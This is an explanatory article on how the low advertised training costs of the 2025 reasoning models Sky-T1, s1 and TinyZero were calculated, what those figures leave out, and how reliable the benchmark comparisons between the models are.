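# What the cheap reasoning models of 2025 cost: Sky-T1, s1 and TinyZero

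## How the three models were made and priced

Sky-T1, s1 and TinyZero are research projects from January 2025 in which teams at American universities further trained an existing language model to work through a problem in writing before answering. All three became known for their low training costs. The Sky-T1 team, at the University of California, Berkeley, said its training cost about $450. Press reports put the cost of s1, from Stanford and the University of Washington, at under $50. The TinyZero team, also at Berkeley, gave a figure of under $30.

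A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers a question. In *Understanding Reasoning LLMs*, Raschka (2025) explains that naming the capital of France takes no reasoning, while finding how far a train travels in three hours at 60 miles an hour takes a little, because the answer depends on an intermediate step. Most current language models can answer the train question, so in practice people reserve the term for models that do well on puzzles, advanced mathematics and difficult coding tasks.

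Each of the three projects started from one of the Qwen2.5 models, which anyone can download for free. The Chinese company Alibaba had already pretrained these models. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text from trillions of words. People arguing about the prices often call the starting model the "base model".

The teams used two different methods to turn an existing model into a reasoning model. Sky-T1 and s1 used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model called the teacher. The teacher writes out traces for a large number of questions. The new model is then fine-tuned, which means it is trained further on a small set of chosen examples. For each question, the training adjusts the model slightly so that each next word of the teacher's trace becomes more probable. TinyZero used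 reinforcement learning, where there is no trace to copy. The model tries answers, a rule scores them, and the training adjusts the model towards the attempts that earned a reward, for instance by being correct. Raschka points out that distillation always depends on an existing stronger model. TinyZero's kind of reinforcement learning instead requires questions whose answers a program can check.

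The prices all rest on one multiplication:

cost of the run = number of chips × hours × hourly rent per chip

The chips are GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, and cloud companies rent them out by the hour. One chip used for one hour is a GPU-hour. The formula gives the final-run cost, which is the rental price of the GPU-hours used in the one training run that produced the released model. Anyone who knows that cost, the number of chips and the hours can also work out the implied hourly rent per chip and compare it with what cloud companies charge.

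Sky-T1 appeared on 10 January 2025, ten days before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, so it was not a reply to R1. According to *Sky-T1*, the announcement by the Berkeley team NovaSky, the target was o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI had introduced the previous September without publishing its weights or the details of its training. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January together with a variant, R1-Zero, that it had trained by reinforcement learning alone. TinyZero followed on 24 January as a direct attempt to reproduce R1-Zero on a very small scale. The s1 paper came out on 31 January, and the s1 model's teacher was a Google model.

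### Sky-T1

The teacher for Sky-T1 was QwQ-32B-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model. QwQ's were public, so NovaSky could run it and collect its traces on problems from existing collections of competition mathematics and programming exercises.

Some of those traces ended in wrong answers, and a model fine-tuned on them would learn to imitate the mistakes. NovaSky therefore used rejection sampling, discarding every trace that failed a check. For mathematics, the final answer had to match the known solution exactly. For code, the team ran the program in the trace against the exercise's tests.

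GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the traces into a uniform layout, which made checking them much more reliable. On APPS, one of the collections of programming exercises, the team at first had to assume that the solution was in the last block of code in the trace, and QwQ scored about 25%. After the rewriting, its measured accuracy rose above 90%, because most of the apparent failures had been correct programs in an unexpected place. The announcement describes the discarding before the rewriting, but for code the rewriting presumably also affected which traces were kept.

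The remaining set had 17,000 examples, by NovaSky's count. The announcement lists 10,000 in mathematics, 5,000 in coding and 1,000 in science and puzzles, which adds up to 16,000; rounding may explain the difference. The team had tried other mixtures first. Training on 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems gave a good result on AIME 2024, a set of 30 US competition mathematics problems used to score reasoning models. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. When the team then added coding examples from APPS, the model solved two fewer problems. NovaSky guessed that mathematics and coding call for different styles of working, and it reversed the loss by adding harder examples of both kinds.

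NovaSky started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. It trained the model on the 17,000 examples three times, in batches of 96, for a total of roughly 530 updates. The run took 19 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

Eight chips for 19 hours is 152 GPU-hours, so $450 works out to $2.96 per GPU-hour. NovaSky says it used the prices of Lambda, a cloud company. WHTop's *Lambda.ai On-demand 8x NVIDIA H100 SXM* (2025), a third-party listing from that September, lists the same kind of eight-chip machine at a similar $2.99 per GPU-hour, or $454 for the run. Lambda's *Train & fine-tune models on a GPU cloud built for AI workloads*, in a version stored in October 2024, lists a lower rate of $1.89 for customers who reserved at least 64 H100s for three years, which would bring the run to $287. The $450 is therefore a fair price for renting one machine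 for a day without a longer commitment. NovaSky may not have paid that amount, since it also thanks Lambda for supporting the work with computing.

### s1

The s1 team (Muennighoff et al., 2025) also started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and used distillation, but it needed far fewer examples. The team collected 59,029 questions, had Google's experimental Gemini Flash Thinking model write reasoning traces and answers for them, and then cut the collection to 1,000.

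They selected questions for quality, difficulty and diversity. Kellogg (2025) explains these criteria in *s1*, a Bluesky thread about the paper. Quality meant, for example, that the formatting was not broken. A question counted as harder if the teacher produced a longer trace for it or if models did worse on it. Diversity meant covering more subjects. Most of the selected questions are mathematics and science, but the programmer Simon Willison also found 15 cryptic crossword clues in the published data.

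The run was so cheap largely because of the selection. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or 6.9 GPU-hours (rounded to 7 in the paper). Sky-T1's training had used 17 times as many examples and about 22 times as many GPU-hours on a starting model of the same size, so most of the gap between the two prices is probably due to the amount of data. Kellogg thought the most surprising result in the paper was that training on far more of the collected questions barely improved the model.

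The other half of the method, which the paper calls budget forcing, adds nothing to the cost of training because it applies only when someone uses the finished model. A reasoning model produces a special marker when it has finished its working. If the working runs past a set limit, the software cuts it off and makes the model answer. If the working is too short, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues as if it had written the word itself. In the paper's example, the model is asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry" and is about to stop at two. After the added "Wait", it goes over the word again and arrives at three.

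Willison notes in *S1* that the programmer Theia Vogel had described the same trick a few weeks earlier. The choice of word mattered slightly. Adding "Wait" twice let the model solve one more problem on AIME 2024, while "Hmm" and "Alternatively" gave no improvement. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, later tried the method on other families of models and found that it helped in some cases but not in others. When it helps, the user pays for longer answers, and the price of the training run does not include that expense.

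That price circulated in three versions, all for the same run. None comes from the paper. Muennighoff and colleagues report chips, minutes and GPU-hours, but give no dollar figure for the run in the main text or the description of the training. "Under $50" comes from the news site TechCrunch. Bailey's library blog post, *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI's o1 'Reasoning' Model* (2025), reproduced TechCrunch's headline and part of its story, and SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI's o1-preview* (2025) repeated the number and cited TechCrunch. In the same TechCrunch story, Niklas Muennighoff, the Stanford researcher on the project, said he could rent the necessary computing for about $20. The third version, $6, is older than either. Kellogg's thread of 3 February gives it in brackets after the chips and minutes, as "so what, ~$6?", without showing the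 calculation.

Dividing each price by 6.93 GPU-hours gives the rent it implies:

| Price given for the s1 run | Where it came from | Implied rent per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| under $50 | TechCrunch's headline, via Bailey | up to $7.21 |
| about $20 | Muennighoff, speaking to TechCrunch | $2.88 |
| $6 | Kellogg's guess | $0.87 |

Muennighoff's $20 is the best figure for s1 because it implies an hourly GPU rent within a few cents of the one implied by Sky-T1's $450. "Under $50" is also true, but it is only a loose upper limit. The $6 figure is too low. It implies renting an H100 for 87 cents an hour, less than half of what Lambda charged customers who signed up for three years. Even at Lambda's three-year rate, the run would have cost about $13.

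Kellogg had marked the number as a guess. When Willison passed it on, the question mark remained in the title of the post ("The $6 R1 Competitor?"), but the text gave $6 without qualification as the cost of 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The Decoder, a German AI news site, reported the correct chips and minutes but miscalculated the total as "about 25 GPU hours", more than three times the true figure. At $2.99 an hour, 25 GPU hours would have cost about $75.

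### TinyZero

In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model without a teacher model. It had 3 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of the other two. They used reinforcement learning on a number puzzle, with multiplication as a second task. The main run used what Qwen calls the base version, which is pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions. ("Base model" has a broader meaning in the arguments about price.) The team also tried the Instruct version.

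According to Raschka, DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero with two kinds of reward. One was for a correct answer, which a program could verify for mathematics and code, and the other was for laying the response out in the expected format. TinyZero applies the same idea to a much narrower task, a puzzle from the television game show Countdown in which players combine a handful of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

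Suppose the numbers are 4, 6, 10 and 25, and the target is 39. The model writes out whatever working it likes and finishes with an equation between two answer tags. A short program then does the scoring. The developers of the training toolkit Oumi (2025) have published a slightly modified copy of TinyZero's scoring program, so it is possible to follow what happens to different answers:

- 4 + 6 + 10 + 25 uses all four numbers but makes 45, so it does not earn the reward.
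- 25 + 10 + 4 does make 39, but it leaves out the 6. Each number has to appear exactly once, so this fails as well.
- 4 × 6 + 25 − 10 makes 39 and uses everything. It scores 1.
- 10 × 6 − 25 + 4 is a different solution and also scores 1, because the program checks the arithmetic and has no model answer to compare it with.

Implementations differ. The version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, accepts equations that leave numbers out, so 25 + 10 + 4 would pass. It also gives a reward of 0.1 for a wrong equation inside proper answer tags, while Oumi's copy gives nothing by default. This partial credit helps early in training, when the model rarely hits the target and would otherwise get almost no signal about what to change.

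The scoring program in Oumi's copy scores only the last line of the response, so the reward doesn't depend on how the model reasons, or whether it reasons at all. But a response that tries a combination, finds that it gives the wrong total and tries another will end in a correct equation more often than one that gives its first guess. Training favours whatever came before the correct answers, so over many rounds searching and checking should become more common. Pan and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter model did develop "self-verification and search abilities all on its own". Model size seems to set a limit, since their smallest starting model, with half a billion parameters, failed to learn to reason on the same puzzle.

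Pan, a Berkeley doctoral student, announced on X that the team had "reproduced DeepSeek R1-Zero in the CountDown game" (quoted in The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*). The claim applies only to that game, a puzzle with simple rules, on which the team reproduced the training method and the kind of behaviour it brings out.

TinyZero's price is harder to check than the other two. According to the project's instructions, readers can experience the "Ahah moment" themselves for less than $30. (DeepSeek had used "aha moment" for the point in training when R1-Zero began to produce reasoning spontaneously.) The instructions specify two GPUs for the 3-billion-parameter model, but not the type of chip, the hourly rent, the length of the run or the GPU-hours. One user's copy of the repository mentions two A100s, an older Nvidia chip, but only for the user's own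 attempt to repeat the experiment.

So only one of the three figures needed to calculate the cost is available. At the $2.99 an hour that Lambda charged for an H100 later in 2025, $30 would buy ten GPU-hours, or five hours on two chips. That is a plausible length for a run with such a small model, but because it is inferred from the price, it can't be used to check the price.

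## What the figures leave out

The three prices cover only the final training runs. They leave out the pretrained model each team started from, the teacher model's reasoning traces that Sky-T1 and s1 trained on, and the experiments all three teams ran to find out what worked. Few of these items have a published price, so anyone who wants the full cost has to estimate most of it.

### The starting model

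The largest omission by far is the pretraining of Qwen2.5. Alibaba trained the series on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the Qwen team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The company has not published the cost or the number of GPU-hours, but there is a standard rule of thumb for the amount of computing:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to predict the token and four to work out how to adjust the model. The starting model for Sky-T1 and s1 has 32.5 billion parameters. If Alibaba trained it on all 18 trillion tokens, the total was 6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

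An H100 can in principle do almost 10¹⁵ of these operations a second, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a more realistic assumption. At that speed, pretraining took about 2.4 million H100-hours, some 16,000 times as many as Sky-T1's run, and would cost about $7 million at $3 an hour.

Other reasonable assumptions would change this estimate a good deal. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of their theoretical maximum speed and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. With those values, the same pretraining would cost between $4 million and $20 million. The technical report gives the 18 trillion tokens for the series as a whole, so the 32-billion-parameter model may have been trained on fewer. But even $4 million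 is about 9,000 times the price of Sky-T1's run.

TinyZero's 3-billion-parameter starting model was cheaper to pretrain. The same calculation gives roughly $700,000, which is still more than 20,000 times the advertised $30.

After pretraining the Instruct model that Sky-T1 and s1 used, Alibaba fine-tuned it on over a million examples, including worked solutions to mathematics problems, and then applied two stages of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning probably added little to the computing bill. Even if every example had filled the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, two passes over a million of them would come to about 66 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the pretraining text. Preparing the data was a bigger job. Alibaba used its previous generation of models, Qwen2, to filter the pretraining text and to write some of it. The $7 million is therefore also a final-run cost that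 leaves out some of the work behind the model.

Small starting models have since become much cheaper to make. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, report pretraining a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch for under $6,900 of computing. The team, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used 1.4 trillion tokens and 22,514 hours on RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards. Over 15 tests the model averaged 57.8%, against 60.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 1.5-billion-parameter member of Alibaba's series. Luo and colleagues estimate that pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B would cost about $217,000, or 31 times as much. (Scaled up to 32.5 billion parameters, their method gives $4.6 million for the larger Qwen model. It assumes that chips run at 70% of their maximum, which they acknowledge makes most of their estimates lower bounds.)

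Part of the saving comes from the assumed rent of $0.31 an hour. Few companies rent out the RTX 5090 publicly because of Nvidia's licence terms, so the team calculated the rate by spreading its own hardware and electricity costs over five years. It says some private providers confirmed similar prices. The $6,900 also covers only one run of the finished recipe. The team first ran trials on Qwen3-0.6B, another Alibaba model, to choose the training data, so even this "from scratch" project drew on someone else's pretraining. The $6,900 run cost 15 times as much as Sky-T1's, for a model about a sixteenth of the size.

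### The teacher's traces

TinyZero had no teacher, so this item is zero for it. For Sky-T1 and s1 it may well have cost more than the training.

NovaSky does not give a price for generating its traces with QwQ or for having GPT-4o-mini rewrite them. The closest figure comes from Bespoke Labs, which rebuilt Sky-T1's dataset of 17,000 examples with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher instead of QwQ. *Bespoke-Stratos*, published within days of R1's release, reports that generating the data took an hour and a half and cost $800. That is nearly twice the $450 for Sky-T1's training run, and a little under five cents for each example in the finished dataset.

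NovaSky could have spent more or less than this. R1 is a much larger model than QwQ, so each of its traces should be more expensive. But Bespoke Labs found that Sky-T1's program for checking mathematics answers often rejected correct solutions because it couldn't find the answer in them. When Bespoke used GPT-4o-mini instead, the share of solutions it kept rose from 25% to 73%. If NovaSky lost traces at the same rate, it had to generate about 40,000 mathematics traces to keep 10,000, compared with about 14,000 if it had used GPT-4o-mini.

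The traces also made a large difference to the result. Bespoke Labs fine-tuned the same starting model as Sky-T1 on the same number of examples, so its training run should have cost about as much. Its model solved 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, while Sky-T1 solved 13. Most of that gap presumably comes from the new teacher and the better checking, which the price of a training run wouldn't include.

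The s1 dataset has only 1,000 examples, which makes it look cheaper than it was. Muennighoff and colleagues selected questions partly by the length of their reasoning traces, so they first needed Gemini's traces for all 59,029 candidates. They also had two Qwen models attempt the questions and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the attempts against reference solutions. They dropped every question that either Qwen model got right, and Claude then sorted the rest by subject.

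The paper's account of this process gives no prices. At the rate for the rebuilt Sky-T1 dataset, 59,029 traces would cost about $2,800, more than 100 times the cost of s1's training run. This is a crude estimate, since that rate also covers discarded traces and Gemini Flash Thinking is a different model from R1. If Google gave the team free access to the experimental model, Google bore the cost. About 51,600 questions had survived the first checks, which makes roughly 100,000 attempts to grade. At a tenth of a cent each, a deliberately low guess, grading would cost $100, five times as much as the $20 training run.

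The figures also leave out the cost of building the teacher models. Alibaba paid for QwQ and Google for Gemini, and neither company has said how much. (DeepSeek later put the cost of turning its own starting model into R1 at $294,000.) Part of a teacher's cost arguably belongs to every model trained on its traces, but there is no obvious way to decide how much.

### Trial runs, chips and salaries

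The cost of the final training run leaves out the other runs needed to find out what works. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on all 59,000 examples to test whether 1,000 were enough. That run took 394 H100-hours, which would cost about $1,200 at $3 an hour. The final run took 7 H100-hours, less than 2% of the total for the two runs. That total excludes three more versions they trained on 1,000 examples each, one set chosen at random, one for variety of subject and one for the length of the traces.

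Testing a finished model also takes computing time. In one comparison, the s1 team kept generating answers to each problem until one fit within a length limit. At the tightest limit, this took an average of 655 tries per problem, or nearly 20,000 answers for the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

NovaSky, the team behind Sky-T1, first tried training models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but these improved only modestly and often produced repetitive text. The team does not say how long these trials took, or how long it spent testing other data mixtures on the 32-billion-parameter model. If training time grows in proportion to the number of examples, training on the first mixture, with 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems, would have cost about $80 to $105. The TinyZero team trained models of several sizes and compared reinforcement-learning algorithms, but it did not publish a total cost either.

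One cheap project did publish its total. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, used reinforcement learning to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and they advertise a cost of $9 for the best result. They adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which is much cheaper than adjusting the whole model. The same paper contains several other prices:

| What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|
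| Training up to the best saved version, and testing that version | $9 |
| One full training run, without tests | $14 |
| That run, with tests of every saved version | $31 |
| All experiments in the paper | $526 |

The team could only tell which version was best by training past it and testing the others. The $9 is therefore what repeating the result would cost a group that already knew which version was best, and a group doing the work for the first time would have paid at least $31. Even the $526 is low for such a project, because Wang and colleagues took most of their training settings from earlier projects instead of searching for good ones. They also started with an existing reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by distilling R1 into a small Qwen model.

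OpenThoughts, at the other extreme, is a large collaboration that set out to find the best way to build a distillation dataset. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In each, the team built a dataset of 31,600 examples slightly differently, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on it and compared the scores. Together the experiments used over 31 million training examples, counting repeats, while the final dataset has 1.2 million. The paper calls this kind of exploration "prohibitively expensive for many researchers".

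Some of their findings would have saved earlier teams money. For example, none of their methods for filtering out wrong answers improved results significantly, so NovaSky may have gained little by discarding incorrect traces. The s1 results are consistent with this, since Claude judged only 53.6% of the answers in the final 1,000 examples to be correct. A team starting today can skip the filtering without paying for the experiments that tested it.

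AI companies also spend most of their research computing on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release, rather than on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of this went to the final runs of released models. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The OpenAI percentage is rough because the total comes from press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last months of the year, and because Epoch AI had to guess that the largest model used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

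In Tina, the $9 final run is also less than 2% of the total cost, so in both university projects with usable numbers the final run accounts for a smaller share than at any of these companies. This is probably because comparisons are much of what an academic paper has to offer, so university teams spend more of their budget on experiments, even though teams that follow others should need fewer. The s1 paper, for example, includes a training run on all 59,000 examples, which someone who only wanted the model would not have done.

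The teams may not have paid to rent their chips either. Lambda and the computing company Anyscale supported Sky-T1. The s1 team did part of its work on a Stanford cluster that the university funds, and the University of Southern California provided the chips for Tina. Yanfu Investments provided computing for Puro-2B. The published prices estimate what an outsider would pay, so free chips do not make them wrong. But $20 in cash would not have been enough to start the s1 project, because the team also needed access to a cluster for all the other runs.

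None of the prices include salaries, which could easily be larger than every other item except the starting model. The s1 paper has ten authors. If only the two who started the project had worked on it, for one month each on a student stipend of $3,000 a month, their pay would have come to $6,000, or 300 times the rent for the final run.

### The argument over which cost to count

Critics say the low figures cover only the last step in a long process but are presented as the price of the whole. Sky-T1's title, "Train your own O1 preview model within $450", drew this complaint. One commenter compared it to an offer to build a Lamborghini at home for $450, where the finished car resembles a Lamborghini in having two seats. NovaSky also wrote that its result showed it is possible "to replicate high-level reasoning capabilities affordably and efficiently", but this is true only for someone who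 already has Qwen2.5 and a teacher model.

Defenders point out that the teams hid nothing. The Sky-T1 announcement names the starting model, the teacher and the model that rewrote the traces, and the s1 paper describes every stage of its data selection. Another commenter on Sky-T1 thought that nobody would expect $450 to pay for training a model from scratch. The starting model is free to download, so later users don't have to pay for its training again. On this view, the final-run cost is the most useful number because it is what the next person will pay.

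NovaSky and the s1 team released their data and code, so anyone can repeat the Sky-T1 run for about $450 and the s1 run for about $20, but changing them costs more. Bespoke Labs, for example, got the recipe, the sources of the questions and the starting model for free, and mainly changed the teacher model and how the answers were checked. With $800 for the traces and perhaps another $450 for training, it would have paid around $1,250, nearly three times Sky-T1's advertised price. A group that wanted a reasoning model for law or medicine would also have to find suitable questions and a way to check the answers.

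Alibaba's models are free to download, but their licences differ. The 32-billion-parameter model is under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use, while the 3-billion-parameter model that TinyZero used has a more restrictive research licence. Both are free because Alibaba chose to give them away, and later users depend on some company continuing to do so.

The critics are right that the prices are a poor guide to the cost of creating a reasoning model when no suitable starting model or teacher exists. But adding the whole $7 million to Sky-T1's bill would be just as misleading, since many other projects use the same download. If 16,000 projects split the cost equally, each share would be about $450. The defenders have the better case on the narrow question of what it costs to repeat a published run, provided the price comes with a clear statement of what it covers. Luo and colleagues do this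 well, listing what their $6,900 excludes and adding that the exclusions "do not imply that the activities are free".

The table sets the omitted items beside the published prices. Amounts marked "est." are estimates.

| Item | Sky-T1 | s1 | TinyZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $450 | about $20 | under $30 |
| Pretraining the starting model | $7 million (est.) | $7 million (est.; same model) | $700,000 (est.) |
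| Teacher's traces | unpublished; a rebuilt version with R1 cost $800 | $2,800 (est.), unless access was free | none |
| Other models' work on the data | rewriting by GPT-4o-mini; unpublished | grading by Claude 3.5 Sonnet; $100 or more (est.) | none |
| Developing the teacher | paid by Alibaba; unpublished | paid by Google; unpublished | none |
| Trial and comparison runs | smaller models and other data mixtures; unpublished | at least $1,200 (est.) | other model sizes and algorithms; unpublished |
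| Support with chips | Lambda and Anyscale | Stanford | unknown |
| Salaries | not counted | not counted | not counted |

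## What ability the money bought

In early 2025, Sky-T1 and s1 scored about as well on competition mathematics as o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o1. They scored well below the full o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and they also trailed o1-preview on science questions. TinyZero is not in this comparison because its team trained it only on a number puzzle and multiplication.

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Muennighoff and colleagues tested s1 and the starting model themselves and copied the other scores from the developers' reports. NovaSky's published score for a model is in brackets where it differs.

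| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting model) | 26.7 (16.7) | 84.0 (76.2) | 49.0 (45.5) |
| Sky-T1 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 (40.0) | 85.5 (81.4) | 73.3 (75.2) |
| o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, most of them easier than those on the AIME. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. Experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7% on them.

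Sky-T1 solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, one more than o1-preview according to NovaSky's figures but slightly fewer according to those in the s1 paper. On the medium problems of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored 56.8%, compared with 54.9% for o1-preview and 40.8% for the starting model.

s1 and Sky-T1 did not match o1-preview on science questions. On GPQA Diamond, s1 scored 14 points lower, a gap of about 27 questions, which is too large to attribute to chance. Sky-T1 was further behind, although NovaSky's announcement describes it as "on par with o1-preview on popular reasoning and coding benchmarks".

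The s1 paper claims that s1 beats o1-preview by "up to 27%" on competition mathematics. That is the relative difference between their AIME 2024 scores, 56.7% and 44.6%. The gap is 12 percentage points, or about four problems. The 56.7% is also the best of several settings. Without budget forcing, which adds "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop, s1 scored 50.0% and led by less than two problems. It took four added "Waits" to reach 56.7%, and with four, its scores on the other two benchmarks were about a point lower than those in the table, which come from a run with two.

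### How fragile the comparisons are

A test with 30 problems is a small sample. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem of this kind, the standard error of its score on n problems is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p near 50% and n = 30, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. For the difference between two such models, it is about 13 points, so s1's 12-point lead over o1-preview could easily be luck. Comparing the models problem by problem would reduce the uncertainty, but probably not enough to rule out luck. Muennighoff and colleagues made this comparison for their own models, and the 95% interval for the effect of training on all 59,000 examples instead of 1,000 ranged from 13 points worse to 20 points better on AIME. The evidence that more data barely helped comes mainly from MATH500, where the interval extended less than 3 points in either direction.

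Scores can also change between runs of the same model on the same problems. The s1 team found that two runs with identical settings could produce the same text for thousands of words, then differ by one word and end with different answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to tiny rounding differences that depend on how many questions the computer processes at once and on the number and version of its GPUs.

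The largest discrepancies come from differences in how teams run a test. NovaSky found that training raised the model's MATH500 score by 6 points, from 76.2% to 82.4%. Training probably didn't make the model worse, although it looks that way in the table by Muennighoff and colleagues, which lists their own measurement of 84.0% for the starting model but NovaSky's 82.4% for Sky-T1. NovaSky's MATH500 scores are lower for every other model that appears in both tables: by 4 points for o1-preview, 5 for QwQ and 8 for the starting model. Sky-T1 would probably also have scored higher under the other teams' conditions. One possible cause is the program that marked the answers, since Bespoke Labs had found that the checker NovaSky used to select training data rejected many correct solutions.

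The s1 paper has a similar problem. Its main table gives one of DeepSeek's distilled models 72.6% on AIME 2024, but its appendix gives the same model 58.3%. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a score depends on the whole set-up, including the prompt, the length limit and the stopping rule, and is hard to compare across studies without those details.

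*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough check on scores from this period. The team first ran nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices of words. Scores on a single test had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. The team then re-tested published models on six mathematics tests under uniform conditions, averaging ten runs on the smallest tests.

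Some scores fell sharply in the re-test. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had reported 43.3% on AIME 2024, the same score as Sky-T1, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. The model averaged 28.0% when re-tested. On AIME 2025, a newer set of 30 problems, it scored 8.8%, compared with 8.7% for its starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that many gains from reinforcement learning were small or came from overfitting to familiar tests, while gains from fine-tuning on reasoning traces held up better.

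They did not re-test Sky-T1 or the 32-billion-parameter s1. The closest model in their results is s1.1-7B, a smaller relative that the s1 team trained on the same 1,000 questions with traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 |
| s1.1-7B | 19.0 ± 3.2 | 21.0 ± 5.5 |

The s1 recipe therefore improved the model, at least at this size, including on problems that appeared after the team had chosen its training questions. But s1.1-7B was still weak, solving about six problems in 30.

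The 32-billion-parameter models' gain over their starting model is more certain than their ranking against o1-preview. Estimates of the starting model's score on AIME 2024 range from about four problems solved to eight. Even if it solved eight, Sky-T1 solved five more than that and s1 solved nine more.

### Why so little training did so much

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the starting model could already reason because its pretraining text contained a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples "just activates" the ability. If so, the $20 run mostly made accessible reasoning ability that Alibaba had already paid for.

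Several results fit the idea that training activated ability the models already had. Extra examples made little difference to s1, and NovaSky's first, much smaller training mixture raised its model's AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 43.3%, the same score the final mixture produced. Only about half of the answers in s1's training data were correct, which makes the data poorly suited to teaching mathematics, but it may be good enough to show a model how to work at length. Smaller models, which presumably have less ability to activate, also gained less. When NovaSky trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming exercises, its LiveCodeBench score rose only from 42.6% to 46.3%.

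The training examples seem to do more than activate an ability the model already had. When the s1 team chose 1,000 examples only for variety of subject, the resulting model scored 26.7% on AIME 2024, no better than the starting model. The teacher model mattered too. The 32-billion-parameter s1.1, trained on R1's traces for the same questions, scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, while s1 scored 26.7% without budget forcing. Hochlehnert and colleagues also let s1.1-7B try each problem ten times. If fine-tuning had only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, its advantage over the starting model should have shrunk with more tries. On AIME 2024 the advantage instead grew from about 6 points with one try to 13.5 with ten.

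For reinforcement learning, there is stronger evidence that the starting model matters. TinyZero's half-billion-parameter model did not learn to search for solutions, but its models with 1.5 billion parameters or more did. Models of similar size can also respond differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used TinyZero's code to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown. Both began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

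The team looked for four habits in the models' working: checking a result, abandoning an approach that fails, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen did these things before training, especially the first two, and Llama rarely did. Reinforcement learning can only reward behavior that a model sometimes produces, so there was little to reinforce in Llama.

To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama before reinforcement learning on Countdown solutions that displayed the habits, written by another model. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched Qwen. It did just as well when all the example solutions were wrong. Examples with empty or meaningless working did not help, so the extra length alone did not cause the improvement. TinyZero's $30 result thus depended on its choice of starting model, but a modest amount of fine-tuning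 could give the habits to a model that lacked them.

Liu and colleagues gave pretrained models 500 mathematics questions before any reinforcement learning and found signs of self-reflection in almost all of them. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did. The Qwen2.5 models also answered every question even when the prompt lacked the usual formatting that leads a model to respond, and Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had included questions with their answers in the pretraining text.

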